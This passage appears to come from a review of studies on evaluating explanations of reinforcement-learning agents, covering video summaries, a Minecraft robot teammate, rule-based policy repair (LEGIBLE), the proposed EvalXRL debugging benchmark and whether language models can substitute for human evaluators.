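Participants formed their first ideas from two clips that everyone saw, so the HIGHLIGHTS clips can have influenced those ideas only through the practice task. The results therefore don't establish that fixed summaries are better for forming ideas and interactive searches are better for checking them. Amitai and colleagues say that the cause of the early difference is unclear and that the groups were too small to test it.

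The checks themselves are more informative. Three of the five HIGHLIGHTS users gave up the correct trigger for a vaguer one. They couldn't ask for the clips they needed, and the system tended to show moments just before a crash, which didn't always include the trigger. ASQ-IT users could, in effect, run small experiments on the recordings by looking for cars in lane 2 that were not above another car, then for cars above another car in a different lane, and seeing whether either began to crash.

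Even so, chance could easily produce a difference as large as 4 out of 8 against 1 out of 5. The fault also suited ASQ-IT, because its trigger was a combination of two menu options. In an earlier study of the system, participants asked for a way to search by speed, which the menus didn't offer. If the car had started crashing above a certain speed, ASQ-IT users would have had no direct way to test for that.

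### Building a house with a robot

In *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*, Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2022) tested explanations while people worked with an agent. In the video game Minecraft, a player and a simulated robot had to build a house as quickly as possible. The robot could collect materials and make some of the parts, but only the player could put them together.

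The robot used two decision trees with four leaves each, one to infer what the player was doing and the other to choose its next action based on that inference. Paleja and colleagues designed the trees by hand and adjusted them in a pilot study, so the study doesn't show whether people could work with trees learned by an algorithm. But the robot followed exactly the tree shown on the screen, so an unfaithful explanation can't have caused any poor results.

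In the first experiment, 48 people watched the game and answered questions about it every two minutes. They saw it with no explanation, with a short phrase giving the robot's current status, and with the full tree. Both explanations helped them understand how the robot made decisions. Only the tree significantly improved their predictions of its behaviour compared with no explanation.

In the second experiment, 30 people built the house themselves, first alone and then three times with the robot. They thought they were working with three different robots, but only the explanations changed. Paleja and colleagues divided the players into 17 experts and 13 novices based on how fast they had built the house alone.

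Novices finished significantly faster with the status phrase than without an explanation. The tree did not make them significantly faster, although it had been the best explanation for prediction in the first experiment. Experts were significantly slower with explanations than without, and slower still when the screen also showed the tree used to infer what they were doing. Paleja and colleagues think that experts already had a good idea of what a helpful robot would do, so reading the explanations took more time than it saved.

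Players still rated the robot with the tree as more intelligent and a better teammate than the same robot without explanations, so here too the ratings were a poor guide to performance.

The difference between novices and experts needs to be confirmed in a new experiment, because the researchers divided the players only after seeing their building times, and both groups were small. Even the novices had played Minecraft for at least 20 hours.

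### Why a team's score can rise

The novices may have worked faster with the status phrase without understanding the robot any better. They could already see what it was doing from its view in a corner of the screen, and the phrase may just have saved them from having to look there.

Explanations can also act as hints about the task. A chess player using SARFA's saliency maps to solve a puzzle, for example, may find the move without learning anything about how the program chose it. Teams may also improve with practice, or because people try harder with a robot that seems intelligent. Paleja and colleagues allowed for the effect of practice by varying the order of the explanations.

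An experimenter can't separate these causes from understanding by comparing only with a group that gets no explanations. The experimenter could add a group that sees explanations of a different robot's policy. If that group does just as well, the benefit doesn't come from knowing how this robot makes decisions. To test hints, the experimenter could give another group the same advice without saying that it comes from the agent's reasoning.

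### Repairing a policy with its own rules

Researchers can measure the success of a repair by the repaired agent's return. *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement* (Tappler, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues, 2025) introduces LEGIBLE, a method that extracts rules from an agent and uses them to improve it without retraining.

One rule that LEGIBLE found in a Pac-Man agent was to avoid going north when there is a wall to the north and no food in that direction. The same should be true of the other directions, but the agent may not have learned this. LEGIBLE uses symmetries that a person has specified to extend the rule to east, south and west, then enforces the new rules while the agent plays. If the return rises significantly, the agent had failed to generalise the rule for going north. Finally, LEGIBLE combines sets of rules that work well together.

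| Environment | Original agent | Twice as much training | Original agent with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, fast version | 48.1 | 74.3 | 193.8 |
| Roundabout | 361.0 | 499.0 | 777.2 |
| Intersection | 11.5 | 11.7 | 12.7 |
| Pac-Man, original size | 1,590.5 | 1,552.4 | 2,013.6 |

The agent's average return on the fast highway rose by 303 per cent, although the paper's text gives the largest improvement as 273 or 274 per cent. Extra training helped much less, so the rules seem to add something the agent would not soon have learned by itself.

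It is less clear how much the improvement depends on extracting the rules from the agent. Tappler and colleagues also tried random rules of similar length, which exposed weaknesses more often than LEGIBLE's rules in three of the five driving environments. On the fast highway, for example, 20 per cent of random rule sets raised the return significantly, compared with 12 per cent of LEGIBLE's. They didn't combine the best random rules into a repaired agent, which would have been a useful comparison.

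The repair also didn't require anyone to understand the rules. A person supplied the symmetries, but the software chose the rules by trying them out. The experiment is good evidence that the method can improve agents, but it doesn't show whether an engineer would find the faults sooner by reading the rules.

### A benchmark for repairs

In August 2026, Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs*, proposed a benchmark called EvalXRL that would compare many explanation methods on the same repairs. A language model would act as the engineer, or "coder", as follows:

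1. The experimenters plant a fault in an agent's training code or its environment.
2. The coder receives the faulty agent, the source code and one explanation method, including its documentation and tools.
3. It uses the method as often as it likes within a fixed budget, changes the code or retrains the agent, and submits a repaired version.
4. A separate computer environment, which the coder can't alter, measures the repaired agent's performance.
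5. Other coders attempt the same repair without an explanation method, or with a description of the fault.

The repair score is

score = (repaired − broken) / (clean − broken)

where each term is an agent's performance and "clean" refers to the agent without the fault. The main version of the score can't go below 0 or above 1.

Suppose the clean agent earns 100 points and the broken one earns 20. With invented results for the repairs, the scores would be:

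| Help for the coder | Points after repair | Repair score | Gain over no method |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation method | 52 | 32 / 80 = 0.4 | |
| An explanation method | 68 | 48 / 80 = 0.6 | 0.2 |
| A description of the fault | 84 | 64 / 80 = 0.8 | 0.4 |

The coder recovers 0.4 of the lost performance unaided, so only the extra 0.2 can be credited to the method. This is half of what the coder gains from being told the fault. If a repair left the agent with 12 points, the main score would be 0, the same as for a repair that changed nothing. Rachum and colleagues will therefore also report the score without limits, which would be −0.1 in this case, to detect explanations that do harm.

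They plan to test three hypotheses:

- Different methods will help with different faults, so a single ranking of methods would be misleading.
- Coders who are told the fault will score highly but not always perfectly, because fixing a fault can be harder than finding it.
- At least one method will make the repair of at least one fault worse than having no method, probably by drawing attention to a real symptom that isn't the cause.

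The paper presents a design without results, and no follow-up with results seems to have appeared by early December 2026. The size of the experiment will matter, especially for the third hypothesis. Rachum and colleagues list nine possible faults and expect to start with three or four methods, so there could be 36 combinations. They plan at least six repairs of each combination and will set the final number after a pilot. With one of the tests they suggest, six pairs of repairs can't give a p-value below 0.016. A single harmful combination among 36 would need a p-value of about 0.0014 to count, which would take at least ten repairs.

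Some of the faults may also be too easy to find in the code. One is a discount factor of 0.3 instead of 0.99, which makes the agent settle for small rewards nearby, as the corridor robot did in the first section. A coder that reads the code may notice the unusual number at once, and an explanation could then add little. Other faults can't be seen in the code, such as when an agent that learned to cool a data centre in summer weather has to do it in winter.

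The result for a method will depend partly on how well its documentation and examples are written. Rachum and colleagues acknowledge this and plan to publish the material. They also acknowledge that their planted faults may not resemble those in real systems, and that a method could raise the repair score without helping the coder understand the fault. For example, a coder might retrain the agent with standard settings and never find out what was wrong.

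### Can language models stand in for people?

A language model can attempt hundreds of repairs at much lower cost than human engineers. Rachum and colleagues also argue that its results are useful in themselves, because language models are doing more of the debugging. If a model will debug the agent, a model is the right user to test. Using its results to predict what would help a person is harder to justify.

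Some evidence suggests that language models can predict which explanations work better for people. In *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs*, Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues (2024) used seven language models to repeat a human study of two kinds of explanation, and reached most of the same conclusions. The results varied between models and depended on whether a model had access to its earlier answers.

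Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley published a larger comparison, *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, in November 2026, with 14 models and five human studies. They expect a model's scores to put the explanations in the same order as people's scores do, but not to match them. The order will be the same if the gap between the model's score and people's is similar for each explanation. In one of the studies, people answered 63.6 per cent of questions correctly after counterfactual explanations and 61.4 per cent after causal ones. A model that scored 20 points higher than people with both would preserve the order. If it scored 20 points higher with causal explanations but only 17 points higher with counterfactual ones, the order would be reversed, with 81.4 per cent for causal and 80.6 per cent for counterfactual.

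In the study most like EvalXRL, 70 healthcare professionals originally tried to improve a classifier with the help of one of three explanation displays. When 14 language models did the task, 12 ranked the displays in a way that agreed with the human ranking more than it disagreed. A random ranking of three displays would do so half the time, and the agreement was clear enough to rule out chance variation in the answers for only five of the models. Kenny and colleagues found that some models had trouble interpreting the information or using feedback from earlier attempts, and they recommend using language models to supplement human studies, not replace them.

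*Can LLM Assist in the Evaluation of the Quality of Machine Learning Explanations?* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about LLMs that rate explanations. The LLMs rated having no explanation as worse than having one, but they have systematic biases that differ from those of human judges.

Models may also have learned too much about a task during training. In one of the five studies, people had learned to estimate blood alcohol levels. Kenny and colleagues replaced this task with an invented problem because the models had probably seen the real formula in training. Rachum and colleagues expect a similar problem with common programming faults, and plan to include unfamiliar combinations of them. The same concern applies to the LINT score, in which language models explain and rebuild programs.

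Rachum and colleagues describe two further warnings from research on language models. In the ALMANACS benchmark, no explanation method helped one model predict another's behaviour better than it could without an explanation. In AuditBench, tools that scored well by themselves often failed to help a model investigate a problem. The explanations and tools may have been poor, or the models may have been unable to use them properly. We can't tell which without having people do the same tasks.

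For similar reasons, Rachum and colleagues seem to go too far in saying that a method which fails with a language model is unlikely to help a person. A video summary that would save an engineer a day may be of no use to a model that reads thousands of lines of code in seconds. People may also spot odd movements in a video more easily than a model does. Rachum and colleagues plan to compare the coder's results with the judgements of about 12 people with software experience, and say the benchmark should serve only as a filter until then.

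### Helpful explanations that are not faithful

A successful task test is evidence that an explanation is useful for that task, kind of user and kind of fault. Olson and colleagues' altered screens helped people without machine-learning experience find an agent that couldn't see an object. That result isn't evidence that the screens would help anyone find a wrong discount factor, which doesn't affect what the agent can see. Paleja and colleagues' results show that the user matters too, since the status phrase that helped novices may slow down an expert.

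A task test also doesn't establish that the explanation was faithful. The altered screens exposed the fault because the ship never moved, even though the method used to make them often fails to produce the intended action. A checklist with the step "switch off every lamp in the building" would also help engineers find the corridor robot's fault, although it contains no information about the robot's network.

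Conversely, a faithful explanation can be unhelpful, as the Minecraft experts found with trees that described the robot's policy exactly. Researchers who want to claim that an explanation is both faithful and helpful need to test both. According to *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, most experiments with people don't thoroughly check beforehand whether the explanations are faithful, so some may be measuring only a placebo effect.
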